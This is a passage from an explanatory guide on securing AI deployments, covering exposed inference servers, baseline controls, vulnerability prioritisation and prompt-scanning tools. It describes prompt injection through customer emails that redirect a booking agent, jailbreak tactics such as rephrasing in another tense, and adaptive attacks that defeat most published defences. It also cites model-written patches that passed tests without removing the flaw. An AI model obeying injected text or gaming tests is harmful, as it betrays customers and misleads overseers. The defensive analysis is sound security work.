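A common mistake is to plan for only one kind of attacker. A firm that plans only for scanners might close every port and still let an email redirect an excavator. One that plans only for foreign intelligence agencies might buy expensive monitoring while leaving its gateway unpatched, or decide that defence is hopeless. Giving the whole firm one score, as Cyber Prep allows, can hide these gaps, so keeping a separate row for each attacker and route is safer.

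Another mistake is to rely on obscurity. Being little known makes a targeted attack on the rental firm less likely, but it makes no difference to a scanner. Moving Ollama to an unusual port would help only against scanners that try just the usual one. Using obscure software gives somewhat better protection, though less as AI agents make such software easier to study. Secret names are more useful as an alarm than as protection, since a stranger who knows one must have learned it somewhere.

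The mistake specific to AI is to trust the model like an ordinary component. If the firm puts the model and the booking database inside one trust boundary and assumes everything inside is secure, it will never examine what the model could do to the database. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security company NCC Group, recommends treating a language model as a potential attacker and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have.

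Applied strictly, that rule would make the agent useless, because it couldn't read any bookings. A workable version gives the agent only the rights of the customer whose email it is answering. The program that fetches the bookings has to enforce this limit, because an attacker might persuade the model to ignore an instruction. A malicious email could then expose or alter only one customer's bookings. The firm would still have to check that the email came from that customer, which the model can't tell from reading it.

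## Baseline controls against opportunistic attacks

Baseline controls are the basic protections every deployment should have. Each one blocks a step in an automated attack on an AI server or limits what the attacker gains from that step. Blocking a single step can stop the attack, because many of the programs that carry out these attacks have no alternative if one step fails. For example, a scanner that can't connect to a server can't read its model list.

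| What the attacker has to do | Control |
|---|---|
| Connect to the server | Keep it off the public internet |
| List the models, send prompts, change models | Require a login |
| Run code through a known flaw | Patch quickly |
| Sign in as a member of staff | Multi-factor login |
| Use a stolen key | Short-lived, narrow keys |
| Run up a bill | Caps on spending and request rates |
| Fetch a miner or load a model from outside | Restrict outbound connections |
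| Go unnoticed | Log use and read the logs |

### Keeping the server off the internet

According to Ollama's *FAQ*, a new Ollama server listens only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, which keeps the server private. If the operator sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, the server listens on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses, including any public one. The FAQ uses this value as its example of how to change a setting on a Mac or on Linux, with no warning beside it.

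A safer way to share the server is through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a laptop at home join the office network. Staff have to connect to the VPN each time, and somebody has to manage their accounts, but internet scanners can't find the server.

This control can fail without the operator noticing. Many people run Ollama in Docker, which packages a program and its dependencies in a container. Cornelißen warns that Ollama's own Docker example makes the port reachable from other machines, and that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't help because Docker routes traffic around it. The operator has to tell Docker to publish the port only on 127.0.0.1. Cornelißen recommends testing from another network, such as a phone's hotspot. Even if nothing answers, the server may still be reachable over IPv6, on another port or through a forgotten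 tunnel.

A malicious web page can also reach a private server through a visitor's browser, as in the NemoClaw case that The Hacker News described. Isolation doesn't prevent this, but requiring a login would.

### Requiring a login

According to Ollama's *Authentication* page, its local interface requires no login. This is reasonable while only the machine's own users can reach it, but it leaves the interface unprotected once the operator opens the port. The usual remedy is a reverse proxy, a program that checks each request for a password or key and forwards only the valid ones. Ollama's FAQ has examples for the proxy Nginx and two tunnelling services, but these only forward requests, so anyone who copies them has to add a login separately.

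A properly enforced login requirement stops strangers from listing models, sending prompts or planting a model. It adds a little work, because someone has to issue and replace the password or key that each program needs to use the server. The protection fails if the operator keeps a default key, the proxy leaves the original port open, or the login check has a flaw, like the one that made LiteLLM accept made-up tokens.

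Password protection can also fail if the connection isn't encrypted, because anyone who can watch the traffic can copy the password. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, an earlier version of their survey, that more than 210,000 of 320,102 exposed AI services had no valid domain name. Operators who don't set up a domain name have often skipped encryption certificates too.

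People need a stronger login than programs do, because attackers can trick them into revealing a password. Multi-factor login also requires something like a code on a phone or a physical security key. The gateway's administration page should require it, as should the company's cloud account and code repository. It makes each login slower, and people who lose their phones get locked out. It doesn't protect against a stolen API key, since programs sign in with the key alone.

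### Why Ray leaves isolation to the operator

Ray, a system for running AI workloads on many machines, runs whatever code it receives and assumes that only trusted people can reach it. Ray's *Security* page explains that the system handles a tuning experiment and an intruder's rootkit (software that hides a break-in) in the same way, because both are code that somebody has asked Ray to run. Ray therefore can't block dangerous requests without blocking its normal use. Its developers made whoever provides the machines responsible for keeping strangers off the network.

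This division of labour makes sense for a company with its own network engineers. Developers of AI tools can't know what network each customer has, and an isolated network also protects against flaws in the tools. But under this arrangement, a cluster is open to anyone if its operator doesn't isolate it, as the ShadowRay campaign showed.

Until November 2025, open-source Ray enforced no login (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). Version 2.52 added one based on a secret token but left it off by default. The security firm VulnCheck listed that default as a separate vulnerability, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for local clusters and version 2.61 turns it on for all clusters. In version 2.59, starting a cluster in one common way still only produces a warning if nobody has created a token.

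The work involved helps explain the delay. Every machine needs the same token to join a cluster, and so does every program that connects to it. Because everyone shares one token and it never expires, a company can't withdraw one person's access without replacing the token for everybody. The advice in Ray's documentation is still to isolate the network and treat token authentication as an extra layer. The token does help against attacks through a browser. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, points out that a malicious page may reach the cluster but can't read or guess the token.

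### Patching quickly

A patch removes the flaw that an exploit needs. Version 0.17.1 of Ollama, for example, fixed a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, where the user only has to restart it, but on Linux somebody has to run the installer again. Most servers run Linux, so the machines most likely to face the internet are the ones that somebody must remember to update.

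The main difficulty with patching is testing, because an update can break the applications that rely on a server. Delay is also risky, as the quick attacks on LiteLLM showed, and a company with many systems has to decide what to patch first. Patching can't help before a fix exists, and it doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside or revoke any keys they stole.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

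If a gateway gives each application its own key, valid for one day and for one cheap model, a thief who copies one from a laptop has little to sell and not much time to sell it. But the company then has to run a system that issues new keys, and its applications stop working if that system fails.

Some products don't support short-lived keys. For example, keys for Ollama's cloud service don't expire, so the owner has to revoke them by hand. Short-lived keys also give little protection if an attacker takes over the gateway itself, because the gateway must hold working keys for its providers and can usually get new ones.

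A spending cap limits the damage when all other controls have failed. A firm has to set it with the model provider as well as on the gateway, because a thief who has the provider's key can bypass the gateway. If a firm normally spends 40 dollars a day on models and caps its spending at 100, a thief can add at most 60 dollars a day to the bill, or 1,800 dollars over a month. One software architect, by comparison, received an unexpected bill for 25,000 dollars. But the thief can still use up the allowance every morning and leave the firm's own applications without a model until the next day.

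Rate limits restrict the use of computing power. By default, Ollama queues up to 512 requests and rejects the rest with an error. This protects the server from overload but doesn't give staff priority over strangers. An operator who wants that has to set per-user limits in a proxy.

Strangers may also be able to run Ollama's cloud models on the owner's account if the server is signed in. An operator who uses only local models can prevent this with one setting that turns off the cloud features.

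### Restricting outbound connections and keeping logs

Many attacks require the hijacked server to contact another machine, for example to fetch a miner, join a mining pool or load a model from an untrusted address. An inference server has little reason to make such connections. Cornelißen suggests allowing it to contact only the model stores it needs. A gateway needs a longer list of allowed destinations because it has to reach its model providers and any connected tools.

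Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that containers can normally connect to anything and that the host's firewall may not stop them. On their honeypot, they used a rule that let the server answer visitors but blocked new connections to other machines. They attached it to the user account that runs the services, so it covered every program that account started. On a real gateway, a similar rule with exceptions for the providers could stop the key-stealing program they captured from requesting the machine's cloud identity. The program could still return keys in its reply to the attacker. Such rules need upkeep because each new tool may require another exception.

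Logging doesn't block attacks, but it can reveal one that would otherwise continue for months. For example, an operator who regularly compared the model list with what the team had installed would have noticed the markers that Rapid7 found. Because deleting an unexplained model isn't enough, Cornelißen advises disconnecting the server, saving its logs and if possible its disk, replacing every password and key it could read, and rebuilding it.

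Logs don't help if nobody reads them, and they can also be wrong. In a common container set-up, the network software replaces each visitor's address with the container system's own. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that no error appears, so the log looks complete even though every request seems to come from the same address. Logs of prompts may contain customers' private data, which the company then has to protect.

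### The Cyber Essentials tests

The best evidence on basic controls comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014. It certifies organisations that have five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. It covers the controls that would keep a scanner out of an Ollama server, but it isn't specific to AI and doesn't test spending caps or key lifetimes.

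*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a Lancaster University report, tested the scheme on 200 vulnerabilities chosen at random from the CVE lists for 2013 and 2014. It covered only remote attacks that required little expertise and used freely available tools. The researchers judged that the five controls would fully stop attacks on 131 of the vulnerabilities (65.5%), partly stop attacks on 61 and fail on 8. For 59 of the 61, protection was only partial because the organisation would be exposed until the software's maker released a fix.

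They also interviewed four small and medium-sized businesses, in finance, specialist services, web development and hospitality, and worked out which flaws applied to each one's network. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, the journal version, Such, Ciholas and colleagues report that 137 of the 200 flaws applied to at least one business. The controls fully covered 95 of these (69.3%), partly covered 40 and failed on 2.

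The original report's summary instead says that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the vulnerabilities in the businesses interviewed, and the government still quotes 99%. That figure includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partially mitigated. The summary also stresses that the businesses would have stopped none of the attacks without the controls, which is to be expected of a network with no firewall, patches or access control.

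The researchers worked out on paper, without running any attacks, what would happen if each business applied the controls almost perfectly, including installing patches promptly. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a typical certified company achieves.

Patching contributed most in the study and access control least, but this ranking probably doesn't hold for AI servers. An attacker needs no software flaw to use an open Ollama server, and the study's sample would have left out a server that simply has no login, because the CVE definition it used excludes systems that deliberately trust every user.

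Later evaluations add little direct evidence. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the second group was similarly confident about its own security, which the evaluators thought was probably overconfidence. They didn't try to count prevented attacks, since breaches can be rare and organisations may not admit to them. Cooper (2023), in *Mind the security gap*, asks whether the scheme has weaknesses in large organisations that could let even a low-skilled attacker in.

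### What insurance claims can show

Insurance data record what happened to companies, which the Lancaster study couldn't do. DSIT cites 2022 claims data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK government has presented a later figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works.

The figure doesn't prove this, because certified organisations differ from others in other ways too. In DSIT's survey, certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and 76% had taken further precautions beyond the scheme. They were also more worried about attacks, at 5.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified.

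A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones 10%, and the certificate doesn't change either figure. If 95% of certified companies are careful, 1.45% of them make a claim each year. If only 20% of uncertified companies are careful, 8.2% of them do. The claim rate is then 82% lower among certified companies, even though the certificate has no effect on claims.

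The way organisations get the insurance may add to the difference. IASME, which runs the scheme, says on its *Cyber Liability Insurance* page that certification comes with cover for organisations that have a turnover below 20 million pounds, certify their whole organisation and opt in. The standard limit is 25,000 pounds. A company that received its cover with a certificate may forget that it is insured, or not bother to claim for a small loss. One that bought the same policy separately may have done so because it expected a cyber incident.

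DSIT's evaluators considered following the same organisations from before certification to at least a year afterwards, which would have been a better design. They compared separate groups instead, partly because that was quicker. Nobody has measured the true effect reliably, but it is probably well above zero, since the Lancaster study shows how the controls would block many common attacks.

### Being harder to attack than the next server

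People often justify basic security by arguing that an opportunist will move on to an easier victim. The NCSC compares the attacks that Cyber Essentials covers to a thief trying front doors to see whether any are unlocked. Most sources that contacted Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot server never returned, which gives the argument some support.

Unlike a burglar, who has time for only a few houses a night and has to choose between them, a scanner can try every server, so the existence of weaker servers doesn't protect a weak one. Hou and colleagues mention public websites that list open Ollama servers, which save visitors the trouble of scanning.

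Making a server slightly harder to attack won't put the attacker off either. In the earlier invented example, a scanner spent 10 cents on each server and earned 3 dollars on average. If every owner halved the attacker's chance of success, the average would drop to 1.50 dollars, still 15 times the cost. The chance would have to fall to a thirtieth of what it was before another attempt stopped being profitable. To protect a server, a control has to make the automated attack fail completely, however weak the neighbouring servers are.

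A flaw in a popular product also removes the advantage that prompt patching gives a company over others. When attackers learned to exploit LiteLLM, a company that had patched everything promptly was as exposed as one that never patched, until a fix came out. Gateways on private networks were safe from scanners throughout.

The argument is stronger when a person has to spend time on each victim. Someone choosing from a list of hacked servers may well skip the difficult ones. But AI agents make it easy to try a second and third way in, as the operator tracked by Wiz did at more than a dozen organisations, so fewer attackers will give up at the first obstacle.

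### How much the basics help against a targeted attacker

Google measured the same protections against both opportunistic and targeted attackers. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* covers more than 350,000 real account takeover attempts and fourteen kinds of extra login check. The table shows the share of attacks that each protection blocked, combining figures from Google (2019) and HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers*.

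| Protection | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery phone number on the account | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's own device | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of login protection hardly matters against bots but matters a great deal against targeted attackers. If an attacker tries five employees and each attempt is independent, a method that blocks 76% of attempts has about a 75% chance of letting at least one through, while a method that blocks 90% has a 41% chance. Security keys are therefore worth their price for anyone who can administer a gateway. However, they protect only the login, so the attacker may look for an API key or bribe an employee instead.

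The evidence for the other controls is weaker. Cyber Essentials grew out of an investigation into attacks on several large organisations, and all the attackers were capable. NCSC says one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. But the attackers used simple methods because those worked, and some would presumably have tried something else if simple methods had failed. The Lancaster study excluded targeted attacks, and DSIT notes that the scheme doesn't address the more advanced targeted attacks.

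These controls mostly make a targeted attack harder. Patching forces the attacker to find an unknown flaw or another route, and a private network forces them to go through an employee or a supplier first. Limits on outbound connections may expose or slow the theft of model weights, but probably not the theft of a research idea. A spending cap does little to stop someone who wants documents. Short-lived keys help if a key leaks once, but an intruder who stays on the machine can take each new one.

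Logs may be more useful against a targeted attacker than against a scanner, because an intruder who stays for months leaves more evidence. The logs also need closer reading, since such an intruder may use a real employee's account and do nothing that looks unusual on any single day.

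## What vulnerability scanning finds and what it misses

Baseline controls can lapse unnoticed. For example, a gateway might miss updates because the person who used to install them has left. A vulnerability scanner automatically checks systems, code or models for known weaknesses, so a company can use one to find such lapses before an attacker does.

### What each kind of scan checks

No single scanner covers a whole AI deployment. The table lists the main kinds and the part of the deployment each suits best.

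| Scan | Input | Check | Output | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside exposure | Internet addresses and domain names | Which ports answer, and with what software | Reachable services and their probable versions | Inference server, gateway |
| Dependency | The list of packages a program uses | Whether a database lists flaws in those versions | Flawed packages and the versions that fix them | Gateway, agent software |
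| Container | A packaged program with all its files | The same, including operating-system packages | The same, often with any passwords left in the files | Inference server, gateway |
| Source code | Code the company wrote | Patterns and data flows that often cause flaws | Files and line numbers | Web application, the agent's tools |
| Running application | A working copy and a test account | Replies to altered or malformed requests | The requests that caused a problem | Web application |
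| Prompt | A model or assistant that accepts text | Whether replies to hostile prompts break a rule | Success rates by type of attack | The model and its instructions |

An external exposure scan repeats an attacker's first steps. If the machinery-rental firm from the threat-modelling example ran one, the scanner would try the ports on the firm's addresses, get a reply from Ollama and report that anyone could list the firm's models. Because the scan tests what strangers can reach, it would catch a Docker set-up that bypasses the firewall even if the firewall's settings looked correct. But it misses any machine left off its address list, such as a test server that an engineer rented and forgot.

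Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. A dependency scanner reads the list of packages and looks up each version in a database of known flaws. For the firm's gateway, it might report both LiteLLM and Starlette, the web framework with a flaw that attackers combined with one in LiteLLM. These scans are quick, and many results come with a fix. But a result shows only that the flawed version is present, and the program may never use the flawed part.

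Container scanners make the same comparison for everything packaged with a program. They can raise false alarms because Linux distributors often fix an old version of a package without giving it the new version number. Some tools also inspect model files for code that would run when the files are loaded. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that contained such code.

Source-code analysis checks the code a company writes itself. Simple rules flag risky functions. More careful ones trace a value from where an outsider can supply it, such as a web form, to where it could do harm, such as a database query. Such a rule might have flagged LiteLLM's function for testing tool connections, which ran whatever command the caller supplied. But a developer could have dismissed the warning, since the function was meant to run a command. Similarly, the firm's agent has to put customers'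 emails into its prompts, so a rule against passing outside text to the model would flag its normal work.

A scanner for running applications sends them altered requests and examines the replies. It might log in as one customer and request another customer's bookings. It doesn't need the source code, and the firm can repeat the request to confirm the problem. These requests can create or delete records, so the firm should test a copy of the application. The scanner tests only the functions it reaches, so it could miss one that appears after staff approve an order.

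### Deciding what to fix first

A scan can return far more findings than a company has time to fix. To choose which ones to fix, the company can use a severity score, a prediction of whether attackers will exploit a flaw, and a list of flaws they have already exploited.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how complex an attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and how badly the attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. In an example from SANS Internet Storm Center, an unexploited flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware groups are using.

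The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days. Radical Notion's *What is EPSS?* explains that the estimate changes daily and comes with a rank against all other scored CVEs. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 improved on the previous one by 23%, though the company's team helped create the system.

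An EPSS score of 0.3 estimates a 30% chance that a vulnerability will be exploited somewhere on the internet, not at a particular company. A company that runs the vulnerable software on a private network has a much lower risk, while one that exposes it to the internet can expect an attempt soon after mass exploitation begins.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes the third source, a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January and 27 November 2026, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. The catalogue is strong evidence that a listed flaw matters but weak evidence that an unlisted one is safe. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes a similar test using real vulnerable servers as decoys. In the first half of the year, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against these servers,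 and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Attackers used two of the unlisted flaws, both in Langflow, the tool for building AI applications, to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. VulnCheck sells exploitation data and so benefits from showing gaps in a free list, but it recorded these attacks directly.

In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives them. Agencies must fix the most urgent flaws within three days. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Opportunistic attackers need exposed systems and exploits they can automate,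 so the order gives most weight to mass attacks. That priority suits the great majority of systems, but is less suitable for the few that a foreign state has targeted.

### An example with 1,000 findings

The makers of EPSS measure a method of choosing fixes by its coverage and efficiency. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that these are new names for recall and precision, two standard measures in statistics:

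coverage = exploited flaws fixed / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws fixed / all flaws fixed

Suppose a company's scanners report 1,000 flaws and attackers somewhere will exploit 14 of them, but the company can't tell which. These numbers are invented.

| How the company chooses | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw above a certain CVSS score | 500 | 12 | 86% | 2.4% |
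| By EPSS, CISA's list and exposure together | 60 | 11 | 79% | 18% |

The severity score does less than twice as well as chance, since fixing 500 flaws at random would catch seven of the 14 on average. The second method does about 13 times as well as chance, since fixing 60 at random would catch fewer than one on average.

If each fix takes two hours, the first method takes 1,000 hours and the second 120. At 50 dollars an hour, the 440 extra fixes cost 44,000 dollars and cover one more exploited flaw, which attackers may never use against this company. A firm with one administrator should start with the second method's 60 fixes.

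The calculation counts only recorded exploitation, which leaves out many targeted attacks. Patchstack, CrowdSec, the Shadowserver Foundation, Wordfence and VulnCheck itself were between them the first to report half of the 495 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted in the first half of 2026. All five protect large numbers of websites, collect reports from many networks or run decoys, so they are well placed to notice an exploit that attackers try against many targets. An attacker who has saved a flaw for use against one ministry would avoid the systems they monitor, and the ministry might never discover or report the attack.

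Suppose attackers have quietly used four more of the 1,000 flaws against chosen victims. These flaws are severe but look unlikely to be exploited, so the CVSS method catches two of them and the other method none. True coverage is then 14 of 18 (78%) for the CVSS method and 11 of 18 (61%) for the other. The gap has grown from 7 percentage points to 17, but the company would still calculate 86% and 79% from the published data.

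A company that expects targeted attacks can fix the 60 first and then any severe flaw, whatever its EPSS score, on a route to the company's most valuable asset, but it shouldn't go back to fixing all 500. If unreleased weights are on one server, this may add only a dozen fixes.

### New flaws and slow fixes in 2026

By mid-November, more than 100,000 CVEs had been published in 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026), more than double the 2025 total (Jørgenrud, 2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a news story about a study by Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026).

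VulnCheck found that attackers newly exploited 10% more flaws in the first half of the year than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. The 495 newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Attackers may eventually exploit more than 1.4% of the flaws published in 2026, because the 495 included many older ones. For about 30% of them, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication. Some of this year's flaws may also become useful to attackers later, so companies can't ignore last year's unpatched findings.

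Other counts of exploited flaws vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Empirical Security has evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited every month, presumably including old flaws that attackers keep trying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers a narrower set. Greig reports 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

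Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers turning newly published flaws into working exploits faster, possibly by using AI to compare patched software with the previous version. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in the two previous years. Google's figures cover two more months, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two sources.

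For 23% of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count, evidence of exploitation appeared on or before the day the CVE was published. A scanner that looks up published flaws couldn't have warned of these in time. Of the 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products, including Ollama, LiteLLM and Ray.

### The Vite exploit

Developers use Vite to build web pages, such as the front end of a chat assistant. It includes a small server for previewing work, which normally accepts connections only from the developer's own machine. On 10 November 2026, Vite's maintainers fixed a flaw that let strangers run code on this server if the developer had opened it to the network. They rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10.

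The first exploit arrived five days later. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* describes four versions of the exploit that reached the company's honeypots between 15 and 22 November. They searched for passwords, cloud credentials, the settings of AI coding assistants and any keys held by running programs. One address sent 553 requests in 37 seconds, which suggests an automated scan. A company that ran its scanners on the first of each month would not have run one in time to react.

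More frequent dependency scans might not have helped either. When HoneyLabs published its account on 23 November, the flaw still had no CVE number, and Vite's advisory was missing from GitHub's general advisory database. A scanner relying on these sources would have missed the flaw. EPSS scores only CVEs, so it couldn't rank the flaw.

An outside exposure scan, by contrast, could have reported the open server months earlier, without any information about the flaw. A preview server has no reason to be on the internet, so closing it would have been right even without the flaw. Companies can use exposure scans to prevent attacks through flaws that nobody has catalogued yet.

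### Flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

AI has also increased the number of flaws waiting for a fix. Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, in which its models search widely used software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%.

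VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference between this figure and the 629 to how each defines a fix. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck's number therefore understates the progress, but most of the reported flaws remain open on either count.

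The 94.2% figure covers only the one-sixth of possible flaws that the firms reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Maintainers' experiences vary widely. Anthropic sent 372 reports to radare2, a software analysis program that one person maintains as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the maintainer, who writes as pancake, reports finding no false positives among them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities and that six described low-severity ones. They hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Part of the difference may come from what each project counts as a vulnerability, since a crash that an attacker can't exploit may still be a real bug.

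The radare2 case also shows that a clean result from an older tool may mean little. Pancake had spent years checking the code with source-code analysis and with fuzzing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Earlier in 2026, pancake had also fixed everything reported by Daybreak, OpenAI's vulnerability-finding service, but Anthropic's scanner then found hundreds more.

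A fix may also be incomplete. In Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, two leading models wrote patches for six complex vulnerabilities. The patches rarely closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without breaking something else, and some passed the tests without removing the cause. If a maintainer released such a patch, dependency scanners would probably report the new version as safe.

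A dependency scan can't report these unfixed flaws while only Anthropic and a maintainer know about them, because they aren't in any public database. An attacker with a capable model might still find one independently. VulnCheck argues that the danger has been exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. This is good evidence that mass attackers haven't made much use of them so far. But the count excludes flaws that have no CVE yet, and it would miss an attacker who quietly used one against a single victim.

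### Scanning a model with stored prompts

The scanners described so far test software and don't show how a model will respond to hostile text. Prompt scanners such as garak and PyRIT test for that. Both are free. NVIDIA is associated with garak, and Microsoft develops PyRIT.

A prompt scanner sends an attack prompt to a model and passes the reply to that attack's grader, which decides whether the attack succeeded. *garak* (2024) presents the scanner of the same name as a way for security staff without a background in machine learning to assess a model. Garak mostly sends stored prompts. By December 2025 it had 33 categories of test, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). One category checks whether changing the tense of a harmful request gets it past a model's refusals. PyRIT instead has a second language model write the attacks, and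 can continue a conversation over several turns.

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared these two tools with Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran about 5,000 prompts from the four scanners against four models. The table shows how often each scanner reported success with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules.

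| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

The scanners also identify different models as the weakest. Command R did worst on garak's prompts but second best on PyRIT's. A score therefore depends on the scanner at least as much as on the model, and a supplier's claim that its model blocks 92% of attacks means little unless the supplier names the test. Companies can still use one scanner to compare two models, or to test an assistant before and after changing its instructions.

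### How often the graders err

Brokman and colleagues checked the graders by labelling more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, one of garak's graders misjudged 37% of the successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which use language models as graders, were more reliable on average.

Simple graders look for particular words. One treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had written that it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. Language models used as graders made different mistakes. One marked an attack as failed because the reply contained a refusal, even though the forbidden answer followed it. In another test, a scanner marked a proper refusal as a failure because it didn't include a way for users to make reports, which was never a requirement.

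Such errors can mislead even when they cancel out in the total. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts succeed. A grader that misses 37% of the successes will report 63 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 failures, it adds 45 false alarms. The scanner then reports 108 successful attacks, close to the true 100, but 45 of those attacks failed and 37 successful ones are missing. Developers who used this report to repair the model would waste much of their time.

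These results come from late-2024 versions of the four tools, all of which may have improved since. A company can measure the current error rate by having someone grade about 100 replies by hand. Brokman and colleagues suggest that a scanner shouldn't count as testing for a kind of attack unless its grader is accurate enough on that kind.

When the company scans an agent, it can often check what the agent did instead of grading its text. The rental firm could run the scan on a copy of its agent and check whether any delivery address in the test database had changed. This would also test how the firm had connected the model to its tools and documents, and a scan of the model alone would miss any weakness there.

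### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Even a perfect grader can judge only the attacks it receives. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the original tests had found attack success rates close to zero.

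The low figures may have been correct for what they measured, which was how the defences performed against attacks that nobody had adapted to them. A fixed test is much like an opportunistic attacker who sends the same few tricks to every chatbot, whereas a targeted attacker can study the replies and try again. The researchers had time, skill and computing power, so their results are more representative of a determined attacker than a typical one.

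If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So if all 3,000 stored prompts fail, the success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%. If the grader misses 37% of successes, the limit rises to about 0.16%. The real limit is higher because many stored prompts are variations on one idea and tend to succeed or fail together. These limits don't apply to an attacker who looks for a different kind of prompt, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test.

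Some scanners adapt to a model's replies to a limited degree. In Brokman and colleagues' comparison, PyRIT's multi-turn conversations succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time, compared with 9% for its single prompts. Against Mistral Small, the conversations did worse than single prompts, at 19% compared with 30%. The researchers used only 20 conversation prompts, so these differences are uncertain. Following up on replies can evidently make a large difference for some models, but automated conversations don't replace expert red-teamers, who attack a system by hand to find its weaknesses.

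Fixed prompts are still worth running after every change. If a well-known trick failed against an assistant in October but works in November, the firm has found a mistake with almost no effort. The danger is that the firm will improve the assistant until it passes those particular tests, then treat the pass rate as a measure of its safety.

### What a clean scan shows

How reassuring a clean scan should be depends on how likely the scanner was to detect a weakness if there was one. Let p be the chance, before the scan, that a deployment has a certain kind of weakness, and let s be the chance that the scanner would detect it. After a clean result, the chance that the weakness is there is

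p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

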